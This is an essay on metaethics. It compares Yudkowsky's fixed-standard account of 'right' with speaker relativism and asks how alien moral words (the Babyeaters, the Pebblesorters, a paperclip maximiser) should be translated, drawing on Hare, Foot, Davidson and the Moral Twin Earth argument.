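In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky argues that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might then kill, but it would not be right, because something other than morality would be controlling his actions. The meaning of "right" doesn't depend on the state of his brain at the time.

This verdict refutes the view that "right" means "whatever the speaker wants at the time", but not Dreier's speaker relativism, which gives the same verdict because speakers judge the world with the pill by the moral system they have today.

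The two views differ on whether the man would be right to say "Killing is right" after he has swallowed it. According to speaker relativists, the word has kept its meaning, because it still picks out whatever the speaker's moral system favours, and his remark is now true. According to Yudkowsky, if the word has kept its meaning, the remark is false. It could be true only if the man were using "right" for a new standard, and then he would be talking about something else.

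Yudkowsky also imagines offering a man named Gary a pill that would change his preferences, which Gary refuses to take. Yudkowsky takes this as proof that when Gary asks what is right, he is asking about things like fairness and fun, not about what would match his brain's current preferences.

A commenter objected that the proof fails. Even if Gary wanted the world to match his current preferences, he would still refuse, because the new Gary would frustrate them. His refusal shows only that he wouldn't accept just any preferences he could easily satisfy. The commenter suggested a better test, in which Gary can go back in time and give the pill to his two-year-old self. Gary would then have grown up with different preferences, and the world might match those well. If he still refuses, he doesn't simply want the world to suit whatever preferences he has today.

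But even the time machine case does not rule out one rival account, on which "right" means "favoured by the standard that I actually have today, in the history that actually happened". This description picks out the same acts as Yudkowsky's long list in every imaginable case, so no example involving a pill can distinguish the two accounts. They differ only over why an act is right. On Yudkowsky's account, pressing the button is right because a child will live, whereas on the rival account it is right because the speaker has a standard that favours the child's living.

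### What moves us and what justifies the act

Yudkowsky chooses the first account and defends it by separating two senses of "Why do we save babies?", one about cause and one about justification. The cause is that saving babies is right, which he considers a logical fact about what the standard implies, and that human brains respond to facts of that kind. The justification is only that saving babies is right. If it also included human psychology, he says, he would be a relativist and would have to accept that eating babies would be right if we wanted to do it.

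This distinction also explains how he can study human brains to learn about morality without claiming that morality is about brains. He wanted to build an AI that does what is right, and he thought its designers would have to copy the standard from human brains because it is written down nowhere else. The standard would still not be about brains, just as a soup recipe copied from the only surviving cookbook is about soup, not the cookbook.

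The philosopher Richard Chappell proposed a more formal version in an exchange with Yudkowsky about rigid designation. Rigid designators are expressions, such as the name "Ann", that refer to the same thing even when we describe other possible worlds. Another participant gave the standard example of "water". On a common view, we pick out water as the stuff that fills rivers and quenches thirst, and this stuff turns out to be H2O. If we imagine a world in which some other chemical fills the rivers, we should say that those rivers contain no water, because "water" refers to H2O and the description only helped us identify it.

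Chappell suggested that our idealised desires, meaning what we would want if we were fully informed and had reflected coherently, likewise determine what "right" refers to. The word refers to the things we would desire, such as love and friendship, not to our desiring them, so murder would still be wrong in a world where we wanted to murder.

Yudkowsky had earlier resisted the comparison. He said that someone who hears the sound "numbers" and thinks of geometry has attached the sound to a different thing, not said anything false. As another commenter noted, this misses the point. Rigid designation concerns what a speaker's word refers to when she describes other possible worlds, and it allows that people in those worlds may use the same sound for something else. Yudkowsky said Chappell's account sounded good, but asked Chappell whether he could restate it without the notion of reference.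 He was uneasy about explaining how moral concepts came to pick out certain properties, and preferred to explain how they came to have the power to move us.

Chappell's version answers the complaint that Yudkowsky has made morality depend on human psychology, but it could make him a speaker relativist like Dreier. This would happen if "right" and "p-right" were governed by the same rule, that a word refers to whatever its speakers' idealised desires determine. In Kaplan's terms, the two words would then share a character and differ in content, as your "I" and my "I" do. To avoid this, Yudkowsky has to deny that any common rule is part of the two words' meaning.

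### Objections about meaning

Many readers thought Yudkowsky had described relativism but declined to call it that. The commenter Yvain compared him to someone who gets rid of Einstein's theory of relativity by redefining "time". An observer on Earth may find that five years have passed since a spaceship's launch, while an observer on board finds that only one has. Each is correct relative to their own frame of reference. We could decide that "time" means time as it passes on Earth, and tell the traveller that she is talking about "s-years". Time would then no longer be relative, but only because we had changed what the word meant.

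Someone else asked why "right" should work differently from "easy". Japanese people find Japanese easy to speak, and nobody calls English the easiest language, without qualification, just because English speakers find it easy.

The best reply is that some words are relative to a person or a standard and others aren't, and that usage is the evidence for which are which. People ask "Easy for whom?", and they see no conflict between a Japanese child who finds Japanese easy and an English tourist who doesn't. They resist treating "right" the same way, as the human does when someone tells her that eating children is "right for them". Almost everyone also agrees that a pill can't make murder right, though a pill that taught you Japanese would make Japanese easy for you. This evidence counts against simple versions of relativism, but it doesn't establish that "right" is fixed, because the assessor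 rule and Dreier's version fit the pill case equally well.

Yudkowsky's own defence relies on an encyclopedia's definition of relativism. By that definition, relativists believe that societies can agree on every fact and still fundamentally disagree about what one ought to do, and that no independent standard could settle the disagreement. He replies that humans and Pebblesorters have no disagreement to settle, and that claims about what is right are true or false in the same way as claims about what is p-right.

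That puts him outside the definition, but perhaps not far outside. One critic observed that a relativist counts any system that would compel some agent after full reflection as a morality, while Yudkowsky counts only the one that in fact compels humans. He says "morality" where the relativist says "the morality that humans have". If this is the only difference, the two could agree about every human and every alien, and disagree only about how to use the word "morality".

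A more serious problem is that humans may not share one standard. A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* imagined two fully rational and well-informed people, Bob and Sally. Bob's standard is ultimately to satisfy as many preferences as possible, while Sally's is to act on principles that every rational agent could will everyone to follow. Each uses "right" for a fixed standard, but their standards differ. Yudkowsky's first premise then implies that they have no common question, so an argument between them about whether to break a promise would be no more a disagreement than one between a human and a Pebblesorter.

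Yudkowsky answers that such cases are probably rare. He thinks humans with undamaged brains are psychologically similar enough that we have good reason to hope for agreement and to doubt that any present dispute is beyond resolving. When one person does differ, Yudkowsky still applies the fixed standard. If three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, demands all of it, it is still fair for each to get a third, because "fair" doesn't mean "what everyone thinks is fair".

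The pie example works because the psychopath is an outlier, but neither Bob nor Sally has a better claim to be using "right" in its normal sense. If ordinary people's standards differ as theirs do, and each person's "right" is fixed to their own standard, then Yudkowsky's theory implies, as the speaker rule does, that Bob and Sally both speak truly and don't contradict each other. The two theories therefore differ in practice only to the extent that humans share a standard, as he expects them to.

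### Objections about authority

The remaining objections apply even if Yudkowsky is correct about what the words mean. They ask what entitles one standard to direct anybody's conduct.

One commenter worried that Yudkowsky's case is entirely symmetric, because it reads equally well with the two vocabularies swapped. Yudkowsky says that he chooses the human perspective "not because it is the human one, but because it is right". A Pebblesorter could write an essay whose true sentences match his one for one, and say that it chooses the Pebblesorting perspective not because it is the Pebblesorters' own, but because it is p-right.

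The commenter Nominull replied that noticing that Pebblesorters care about primes instead of morality doesn't make a theorist a relativist about morality, any more than it makes him a relativist about primes. Yudkowsky thanked Nominull for understanding. The reply is sound as a point about meaning. The number 19 would still be prime even if two mathematicians wrote matching essays, one in praise of primes and the other in praise of square numbers.

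But the critic wanted a neutral way to choose between the standards. In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, a reader named Allan asked why we should choose "Morality_8472", his label for Yudkowsky's standard, over "Morality_11283". Yudkowsky replied that Allan had used the word "should", and asked what it could mean if it didn't already refer to some such standard. In the usual sense of the word, we should follow what is right, and if Allan means "p-should", we p-should follow what is p-right. Yudkowsky doesn't think there is a further, neutral question about which to follow. Even if a great light in the sky announced that pain is better than happiness and told us to kill babies, we would still have to decide whether to obey it.

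The commenter Roko thought he had found a neutral standard. He proposed values that any agent must pursue first to achieve anything else. This definition has no Pebblesorter counterpart, because it doesn't start from anyone's particular goals. Another participant answered that no values are useful for every goal in all circumstances. Even if some were, that would give an agent a reason to want them as means, not as ends in themselves. Money is useful for almost any project, but it would be odd to infer that we should want it for its own sake.

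A related complaint is that "Humans are better" becomes trivial if "better" refers to the standard humans have, since it is unsurprising that humans score well by their own standard. One commenter suggested replacing "because it is right" with "because it is h-right" in Yudkowsky's statement of his choice, and found the result much less convincing.

Part of that effect comes from the prefix, which makes the reason sound as if it were about humans. Another commenter imagined seeing a toddler in the path of a rolling boulder. He would save the toddler because doing so is h-right, and would not also need to think that this is the human perspective. If we replace "h-right" with what it stands for, his reason is that the child will live.

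Yudkowsky accepts that some moral statements become trivial when we spell them out. *The Meaning of Right* applies this to the philosopher G. E. Moore's open question argument. Whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, it seems sensible to ask whether things that fit it really are good, which suggests that the definition has left something out. Yudkowsky replies that the question seems open because nobody can state the whole standard. If we could write it out in full, "Is what meets this standard right?" would amount to asking whether A = A. A follower of Moore would say the question stays open even then, at least for someone deciding how to live.

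Whether humans are better than Pebblesorters depends on what humans and Pebblesorters are like, so "Humans are better than Pebblesorters" is not trivial in that way. Humans could have been crueller than they are. An alien species with our sense of humour and more mercy would be better than us by the standard that "better" names, and we could discover that such a species exists. The only near-guarantee is that creatures will approve of the standard they use when they reflect. So the statement gives a Pebblesorter no reason to defer to us, just as "Pebblesorters are p-better" gives us no reason to start collecting pebbles.

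The charge of chauvinism concerns how Yudkowsky chose this standard. A critic asked why, if we prefer one thing and the Babyeaters prefer another, we should do what we prefer. He thought the honest answer was "because that's what we prefer", and that people dislike it because it seems to let human cultures trample on each other in the same way. Yudkowsky rejected that answer. His own was that children should live, be happy and have fun, and he pointed out that it doesn't mention humans.

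The critic then objected that, of all possible standards, Yudkowsky calls a very specific one "right", and that he found it by looking at human brains. So even if his morality doesn't refer to humans, the critic argued, his reason for calling it morality does. Yudkowsky replied that people look at their own judgements because they can't directly inspect the premises behind them. Looking at their judgements tells them what they have been asking all along, he said, and doesn't rely on a higher principle that whatever humans value is good.

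This reply seems to defeat the charge of chauvinism as stated. A chauvinist about humanity values a standard because it is human, so he would go along with eating babies if all humans came to favour it. Yudkowsky would not, for the reason given in the pill case.

He can't offer a reason that would move a Pebblesorter, and he admits this, because the space of possible minds is too large for any argument to persuade all of them. The commenter komponisto thought that this gave up the whole point of morality, which was to arbitrate between groups with different interests, and that without it whoever has the bigger guns will win. Another reader answered that he didn't think it would be right to destroy or reprogram the Pebblesorters if we met them. On that view, the human standard protects Pebblesorters from humans but can't protect humans from Pebblesorters, who may well find it p-right to reprogram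 us to sort pebbles.

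## When an alien word should be translated as "wrong"

Yudkowsky's claim that humans and aliens don't disagree depends on how the aliens' word is translated. He thinks the novella's translation program mistranslates the Babyeaters' word as "morality", because in his view morality is about saving babies and the aliens are talking about something else. One LessWrong reader compared this to translating the Babyeaters' word for their own species as "human". Each species uses its word for its own members, but the two words apply to different creatures.

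Whether the comparison is good depends on what makes a translation correct. In *Attributing Moral Judgments*, the philosopher Tersman (2009) imagines that we meet a people whose language we don't yet know, and asks under what conditions we should translate any of their words as "right" or "wrong".

### What people do with the word

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought the translation of a moral word depends on what people use it to do. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagined a missionary who lands on a cannibal island with a phrase book that translates "good" as the cannibals' most general word of commendation. The missionary applies the word to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to bold people who collect a lot of scalps. Hare held that they still understand each other, because the cannibals know that the missionary is commending the meek and are surprised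 only by his choice of people. If "good" worked like "red", people who applied it to completely different things would mean different things by it.

Hare separated the meaning of a moral word from the criteria people use to apply it. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, which discusses a book by his son John, connects this distinction to Hare's lifelong concern that different cultures and generations should be able to communicate about morals.

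By this test, we should translate the Babyeaters' moral word as ours, because they use it to praise parents, punish cheats and urge others to act. We should do the same with the Pebblesorters' "correct", because it guides nearly everything they do and they go to war over it.

The paperclip maximiser passes a weak form of the test and fails a strong one. Mary Midgley, in *Is moral a dirty word*, reports Hare's view that a person's moral principles are whatever universal principles he acts on. The maximiser acts on one such principle and wants every other agent to act on it too. But if a moral word must also serve to praise, blame and justify, the maximiser has no use for one except to get more paperclips.

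*Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2012) distinguishes the moral "ought" from the all-things-considered "ought", which settles what to do after weighing everything. Someone can sensibly wonder, "I know that I morally ought to do this, but ought I really to do it?" The maximiser plausibly has a word like the second "ought", even if it has none for "morally wrong".

Hare thought that his test also shows when people contradict each other. In a 1997 passage that Eklund discusses, one culture thinks it wrong not to fight for one's country, and a more peaceful culture thinks it wrong to fight. Hare says that they are clearly contradicting each other, and that the contradiction would disappear if we gave them separate words, "wrong₁" and "wrong₂". He concludes that the two cultures must share a sense of "wrong", which they use to condemn.

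Eklund points out that two cultures can call different things wrong and still use the word in the same descriptive sense, because they may have different beliefs about which acts fit the description. People who disagree about which mushrooms are poisonous can still mean the same thing by "poisonous". So the example doesn't rule out that the two cultures contradict each other because their words share a subject matter, rather than just a use.

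The role test may also fail to show that the two sides contradict each other. Eklund describes a community whose "good", "right" and "ought" guide action exactly as ours do but are true of different things. If such a community is possible, a translator could match every word by role and both sides could still be speaking truly. Tersman points out that moral realists can't accept "right" as the correct translation of a word whose sentences have different truth conditions from ours, because they hold that two people genuinely disagree about morals only if they disagree about whether some proposition is true. Hare can accept the translation, but then the missionary and the cannibals may have only a clash of attitudes.

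### What the word is about

In *Moral Arguments* (1958), the philosopher Philippa Foot argued against the idea that people can apply a moral word to whatever they like so long as they use it to commend or condemn. She compared moral words to "rude", which expresses disapproval but applies only to behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Suppose a man calls it rude to walk slowly up to a front door, but doesn't think this offends anybody. He is using the word without expressing an opinion about rudeness, even an unusual one. He could refuse to discuss etiquette, but if he joins the discussion he has to accept what everyone else counts as evidence of rudeness.

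Foot thought that moral words work in the same way. Someone who calls an act a duty must at least try to show why it would matter if nobody did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes an example from her next paper, in which a man believes he has a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour and praises others for doing so. Unless he can connect the clasping to some human good or harm, we have no reason to regard his claims as moral rather than as part of a game. *Moral Arguments* uses the examples of bans on running round trees left-handed and on looking at hedgehogs by moonlight. If attitude alone made a rule moral, either ban could be a basic moral principle that needed no further explanation.

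One objection is that this rules out alien moralities by definition. Foot replied that people who object this way assume the alien rules are moral, which is what they have to prove. A rule that someone made up for himself would not be a rule of etiquette in any language, and saying so shows no bias towards our own manners. She thought that people who defend their rules in an entirely different way from how we defend our moral beliefs have a non-moral outlook, not a different moral one.

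She also admitted that a particular version of the test might be too narrow. Nietzsche wanted to increase suffering, but he was still a moralist, and a test that excluded him would be wrong. He passes, though, because he connected suffering with strength and individuality, and we can see why someone might consider these good. He would not pass if he had recommended suffering because it puts lines on people's faces.

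The Babyeaters pass Foot's test for similar reasons. They connect eating children with sacrifice and loyalty to the tribe, and their message to the humans appeals to the survival of the species. The test concerns the kind of defence people offer and doesn't require it to succeed, so they pass even though their arguments may be poor and they no longer need to cull their young now that they can prevent births. They would fail if they honoured the practice because it harms children. Foot thought that anyone who considered a trait a virtue because of the harm it does would not even be a moral eccentric.

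The Pebblesorters fail because, if we ask one of them what harm a heap of 8 does, it can only repeat that the heap is incorrect. A defender might say that correct heaps are themselves a benefit to Pebblesorters, because they want them more than anything else. Foot rejected a similar reply from a man who thinks torture is permissible, saying that such a man can't choose for himself what counts as a benefit or a harm. But she was discussing humans, and in her later theory of natural goodness, what is good for a creature depends on its kind of life. The maximiser also fails, because it doesn't claim that paperclips benefit anyone.

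Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau (2014) proposed a more specific restriction on content in *The Moral Fixed Points*. They argue that some substantive moral claims are true because of the concepts they contain. One such claim is that slaughtering people for recreation is wrong, at least when there is no countervailing reason. A code for creatures like us, in circumstances like ours, would not be a moral code if it rejected such claims.

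The Babyeaters may satisfy this restriction too. They kill out of duty, despite loving their victims, so their practice doesn't imply that killing for fun is acceptable. A longer list of fixed points could exclude them, for instance by including a ban on eating one's children. But if the list grew to include every claim humans feel sure of, it would become the verbal decision in favour of our own code that Foot's critics worried about. The Pebblesorters and the maximiser do badly even on a short list, since they object to a massacre only when it disturbs the heaps or reduces the supply of paperclips. However, the restriction may not apply to them if they are too unlike us.

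### What makes the speakers mostly right

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a general account of translation, with no special theory of moral words. An interpreter who starts from nothing can observe which sentences people accept and in what circumstances. But which sentences people accept depends on both what they take the sentences to mean and what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. If a stranger says a certain word whenever a rabbit runs past, the word may mean "rabbit", or it may mean "cat" and the stranger may be mistaking rabbits for cats. Davidson argued that the interpreter can only make progress by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards. This assumption is called the principle of charity. He considered it a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness, because he thought we can't identify someone's mistake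 about a subject unless they share enough of our beliefs for us to know which subject it is. He later extended the principle to people's evaluations.

If Hare's cannibals disagree with the missionary enough, charity and practical role give opposite answers about whether to translate their word as "good". Hare allowed that the missionary and the cannibals might have nothing in common in what they call good. Davidson's interpreter would take that as evidence that the word had been mistranslated.

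The principle of charity supports translating the Pebblesorters' "correct" as "prime", or as some word coined for prime heaps. On that translation, they are right about nearly every heap they discuss, and right to regret some of the big ones. If we translate it as "morally right", they are wrong about nearly everything, since a heap of 7 has no moral advantage over a heap of 8. The same reasoning applies to the maximiser, whose verdicts are reliable if we translate its word as "produces the most paperclips" and absurd if we translate it as "right".

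The principle of charity doesn't support the dictionary entry for the Babyeaters' word, because that entry makes no sense of their praise for honour and friendship or their attempt to persuade another species. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that humans and Babyeaters use "should" in the same way when it comes to tolerating reasonable mistakes. They also agree on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If we translate their word as "right", the Babyeaters share much of our morality and make one terrible mistake.

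A critic could answer that the mistake is too large and too central for them to count as mostly right. Charity has no agreed method for weighing one belief about children against many about loyalty, so the argument from charity for the moral translation here is weaker than the argument from charity against it in the Pebblesorters' case.

### Where the tests part

The table shows whether each test supports a moral translation of the word each agent uses to guide its conduct. The last row adds the strict requirement that the alien word be true of exactly the same acts as ours.

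| Test | Babyeaters | Pebblesorters | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word guides choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The word also serves to praise, blame and justify | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its users link it to benefit or harm (Foot) | Yes | No | No |
| Their code respects the moral fixed points | Probably | No | No |
| The moral translation makes them mostly right | Probably | No | No |
| The word has the same extension as ours | No | No | No |

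The disagreement over the Pebblesorters is partly about which English word we have in mind. Foot's restriction is plausible for "morally wrong", but it's less plausible for Eklund's all-things-considered "ought", because anyone who has to decide what to do needs a word like that. A Pebblesorter might therefore have a word that means "ought" in this sense, even if none of its words means "morally wrong".

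Yudkowsky says that both alien species lack our word "wrong", but the case is much stronger for the Pebblesorters, because two independent arguments support it. The Babyeaters fail only the strict requirement that their word apply to nearly the same things as ours, so his claim about them depends on that requirement.

All these verdicts assume that we know how the aliens use their words. *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, a LessWrong essay from 2026, objects that the novella never establishes this. The ship's specialist says he understands the Babyeaters, and nobody checks whether he does. The essay proposes that before any negotiation, each species should restate the other's position and let the other rate the restatement's accuracy. Without such a check, the crew can't tell a real conflict of values from a misunderstanding that both sides are too confident to notice.

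A commenter replied that this avoids engaging with the thought experiment, like asking whether the runaway trolley has brakes. The commenter also argued that the translator is in effect a superintelligent AI, and that the same doubt would apply to communication between any two minds.

The reply is fair to the novella as a story about incompatible values, since an author may stipulate that the values are incompatible. But the story doesn't stipulate what "good" means in the Babyeaters' language, and the program's reported confidence is only 70 per cent, well short of the certainty expected of a superintelligence. For the proposed check, the crew could ask whether a Babyeater who had never eaten a child could still do something good, such as dying to save the tribe. If the answer were yes, the dictionary entry would be wrong. But the same translator would handle both the question and the answer,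 so the check could expose an inconsistent translation more easily than a consistently mistaken one.

### How finely to divide the word

The critic who brought up Spaniards in 2010 was attacking the strict requirement. In the critic's example, Spaniards care more about family duty, and we say that morality is about protecting freedoms and that they are talking about something else. Once the words were translated properly, Spaniards would agree with us about what is moral, and we would agree with them about what honours family duty. The critic thought this absurd, because the correct translation of the Spanish *ética* is just "ethics", not "ethics-to-Spaniards".

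The same argument can be made within a single language. A defender of slavery could have said that morality is about the proper relationship between the races, and that abolitionists had merely changed the subject. Each side would be right about its own topic, and they would have no real disagreement about slavery. This would be true of every moral dispute, since the parties always apply moral words differently.

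Yudkowsky conceded that humans who seem to disagree about morals may sometimes be talking about different subjects. But he called this "a rather drastic assumption to make in our current state of ignorance", because assuming it closes down further discussion. He thought we owe each other the courtesy of listening to arguments and proceeding as if we really disagree. Another participant asked whether he could see why building that courtesy into his terminology annoys people.

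If the presumption is only a courtesy, it isn't principled, because a policy of listening politely can't determine what a word means. Such a policy also doesn't explain why the presumption applies to Spaniards but not to Babyeaters. The Babyeaters sent a carefully argued message, and telling them they have misunderstood the word "good" ends that discussion too.

The presumption is easier to defend as a claim about evidence, based on Yudkowsky's view that humans are similar enough that they would probably agree in the end. This works well for slavery. As in the first of Harman's two slave societies, defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, so they could be wrong by a standard they shared with abolitionists. The Babyeaters, however, already know the relevant facts about their children. One reader of the novella expected the aliens to stop eating their children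 eventually, seeing the practice as a gap in a morality otherwise like ours, but another replied that the story makes such convergence very unlikely.

A drawback of that defence is that it makes the meaning of a human's word depend on how human reflection would turn out. One commenter asked what Yudkowsky would say if an all-knowing being reported that it takes 80,000 separate moral systems, each consistent, to cover everyone on Earth. He would apparently have to say that people had been using 80,000 different words that sound alike.

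The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives reasons to take that possibility seriously in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He calls the claim that humans would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky thinks that a future without boredom, in which people repeat one ideal experience forever, would be worthless. Some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome such a future. If they would still welcome it after reflection, their values differ from Yudkowsky's much as a paperclip maximiser's do.

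Similarity in other respects doesn't guarantee agreement either. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have the same sort of brains, and often the same style of thinking and the same friends. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer an empty one. Carlsmith borrows an explanation from the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that moral theories agree about familiar cases, such as stealing from the poor, because people designed them to fit those cases, but disagree about cases that nobody has had to judge.

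Once small differences in values matter, there is no obvious point at which a difference is too small to count. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure might define it slightly differently. A single person's values may shift after he reads a book or falls in love, so that only his present self shares his standard. Carlsmith says that certain assumptions push in this direction, but he doesn't present the conclusion as his own view or Yudkowsky's. He thinks that plenty of humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would.

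His worry is about giving someone unlimited power, and it applies to language only if we accept the strict requirement. A tiny difference between two people's standards might matter enormously if one of them controlled the galaxy, but it doesn't follow that they meant different things when they talked about theft. Agreement in the familiar cases may be enough for choosing a translation.

Another invented species shows why the strict requirement is too strict even between species. A LessWrong commenter described the Zaee, winged aliens who think it wrong for a mother to go on raising her son once he is ready to fly. They think this is terrible for the child, so the mother gives him to a friend to raise. They accept that the rule doesn't apply to humans, whose children can't fly, and in most other ways they think as we do. But if humans engineered children with wings and kept them at home,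 the Zaee would be very upset. Although every other test in the table suggests that the Zaee have our word "wrong", the strict requirement implies that they don't, because they disagree with us about children who don't exist.

So species is a poor basis for dividing moral words. It separates us from the Zaee and groups together humans whose values might never converge. Culture is no better, as the Spaniards show, and if each individual has a separate word, nobody can contradict anyone else's moral claims.

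Foot's account of "rude" suggests a different unit, the group of people who hold one another to the same word. No member decides alone what counts as evidence that the word applies. People learn the word from each other, correct each other's uses and answer each other's objections. Spaniards and English speakers have long done this across two languages, and abolitionists did it with slaveholders. Humans and Babyeaters could begin to, since each side understands what the other would count as a reason.

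On this view, Yudkowsky's presumption in favour of humans is reasonable, though it has no special connection to being human. But a shared practice doesn't guarantee a shared extension. If two groups knew all the facts and argued for centuries without converging, their common word might have no definite application to the disputed acts. Beebe accepts this for conversations between people who agree too little.

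## Moral Twin Earth and the case for a shared word

Two groups could argue about morals in the same way and care about the same kinds of things, yet use moral words that are true of different acts. If words with different extensions must differ in meaning, these groups can't contradict each other. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons think anyone who considers such a case will feel that the groups can, and since the early 1990s they have used this reaction against several theories of moral language. McPherson, who has surveyed the debate, counts their argument and Moore's open question argument as the two most influential semantic challenges to normative realism.

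### Water on Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons adapted a story that the philosopher Hilary Putnam told in 1975 about the word "water". Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that its lakes, seas and rain consist not of H2O but of a liquid whose long chemical formula Putnam shortened to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, and is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures. The English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water". Geirsson (2014), in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, quotes Putnam's account of what would happen if a spaceship from Earth arrived. The crew would at first suppose that the word meant the same on both planets. After discovering what the liquid was, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

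If a visitor from Earth says of a glass of XYZ, "That isn't water", and her host says, "Yes, it is", both speak truly and they don't disagree. Once they know the chemistry, they have nothing left to argue about. Putnam held that "water" already referred to different liquids on the two planets in 1750, when no one on either planet knew the chemistry. An Earthling and his double could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about the liquid in front of them, so what a word refers to depends on more than what is in the speaker's head.

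A common explanation is the causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever has the right causal links to people's use of it. H2O has those links to our use of "water", and XYZ has them to the use of "water" on Twin Earth.

### The moral version

Richard Boyd, a naturalist moral realist, extended the causal theory to moral words in 1988. He holds that moral facts are independent of anyone's attitudes and belong to the natural world that science studies. On his theory, "good" refers to the natural property that causally regulates its use, which is roughly the property that people's beliefs about what is "good" tend to describe more accurately over time. The theory gives naturalists a reply to Moore. Geirsson (2005) explains in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism* that it took research to establish that water is H2O, and nobody could have learned it by reflecting on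 the meaning of "water". Moral inquiry might likewise discover what goodness is, even if the question seems open to everyone who understands the word.

Moral Twin Earth tests this theory. Its people also speak a language that sounds like English. They use "good", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate acts, people and institutions, and to reason about well-being. They are normally disposed to do what they call right, and they treat it as especially important when deciding what to do. A visitor from Earth would readily translate these words as moral words.

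Moral words are regulated by different properties on the two planets. We can suppose that the property on Earth is consequentialist, such as producing the most happiness overall, while the one on Moral Twin Earth is deontological, such as following a principle that one could will as a universal law. Horgan and Timmons suggest that temperament might partly explain the difference, since the twins might feel guilt more often and more intensely than we do, and feel less sympathy.

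Now an Earthling says that it is right to kill one innocent person to save many others, and a twin says that it is not right. If Boyd's theory is correct, the Earthling has said that the killing produces the most happiness, and the twin has said that it fails a test about universal laws. Both may be speaking truly. Horgan and Timmons think that this is plainly the wrong description, because the two seem to have different moral beliefs about one question. The argument, adapted from Geirsson's reconstruction, has six steps:

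1. Suppose that a group's moral word refers to whichever natural property regulates the group's use of it.
2. One property regulates "right" on Earth, and a different property regulates it on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So the two words refer to different properties, and therefore differ in meaning.
4. If the words differ in meaning, Earthlings and twins can't genuinely disagree by using them.
5. But Earthlings and twins can genuinely disagree about what is right.
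6. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

The evidence for step 5 is intuition. Horgan and Timmons defend relying on it by assuming that competent speakers have an intuitive mastery of the rules that govern their words. They point out that philosophers already trust such intuitions about Putnam's "water".

### Why the argument reaches beyond Boyd

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, name Boyd, David Brink and Peter Railton as their targets, but their argument does not depend on causal regulation. It works on any theory in which some fact about a group determines what its moral words are true of. We imagine a second group whose words play the same part in their lives, but for whom that fact differs in a way that makes the theory assign those words a different extension. Sean Holland, for example, aimed the argument at theories that compare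 moral properties to colours and other properties defined by the responses they produce. Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, replies that Holland's version fails against theories that explain only basic notions such as harm and benefit in this way, and then build morality out of those notions.

The recipe also works against most of the proposals about the Babyeaters. Under Dreier's speaker relativism, each speaker's moral system determines the extension of "wrong", so an Earthling and a twin would both speak truly. Chappell's suggestion that our idealised desires determine what "right" refers to has the same result if the twins' idealised desires differ from ours. Even the assessor rule is at risk, although it gives the parties a single claim to accept or reject. Väyrynen notes in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that the objection also excludes the possibility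 that each party's utterance is true relative to its own perspective.

Yudkowsky would apparently have to give the twins a prefix and say that they discuss t-right, not right. This is much harder to accept than his claim about the Pebblesorters, because the twins argue about killing, promises and happiness, just as we do. Horgan and Timmons accuse a related theory of chauvinism because it builds humanity's moral outlook into moral concepts. Yudkowsky's answer to his own critics, that his standard never mentions humans, doesn't meet this charge, because the complaint is that beings who reason about the same subjects as we do turn out to have no moral beliefs.

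Hare's theory handles the case well, since the twins use "right" to commend and so share our word. Philosophers in his tradition, often called non-cognitivists, hold that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts, and they often use Moral Twin Earth against their rivals. But opposed attitudes towards a sports team don't amount to a moral disagreement, so non-cognitivists must specify which attitudes are moral. Björnsson and McPherson's *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* reports David Merli's argument that this difficulty weakens non-cognitivists' use of Moral Twin Earth.

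### Is the case fully described?

Merli had earlier complained that the example leaves out too much and loses its force when someone fills in the details. One important omission is what would happen if the two communities kept thinking. They may speak differently now because one of them has made mistakes that it would correct with more thought.

Väyrynen turns this into a dilemma, using Boyd's requirement that a word's use must let people learn more about what it refers to. Suppose first that further reasoning would lead the two communities to agree. Then one property probably regulated both words all along, and the communities merely had competing theories of it. Boyd's theory then fits the intuition that they disagree.

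Suppose instead that the two communities would never converge, even without bias or bad luck. A moral realist has to say that at most one of them is on the way to the truth about goodness, so they must differ in some other way. Perhaps "good" plays a different role in one of them, or one started with too many false beliefs about goodness, or one uses less reliable methods for investigating it. Väyrynen argues that any of these differences would make it unclear whether the two words refer to the same thing. For instance, if the twins' methods reliably lead them to the truth about something other than goodness, we might conclude that they are talking about that other thing.

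A defender of Horgan and Timmons can reply that the intuition persists even if the two sides never converge. Consequentialists and Kantians on Earth have argued for more than two centuries, and hardly anyone concludes that they are talking about different things. If we learned that they would never agree, many of us would still think they had been disagreeing.

The hope that everyone would converge also depends on what ideal reasoning requires. If it only requires people to be consistent and well informed, groups that start with different values may not converge, as Bob and Sally might not. If it also requires them to give the right considerations the right weight, naturalists must explain why our weighting is right and the twins' is not. They can't settle this by pointing out that our weighting tracks goodness, because a theorist on Moral Twin Earth could say the same of the twins' weighting.

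### Can we judge a language that we don't speak?

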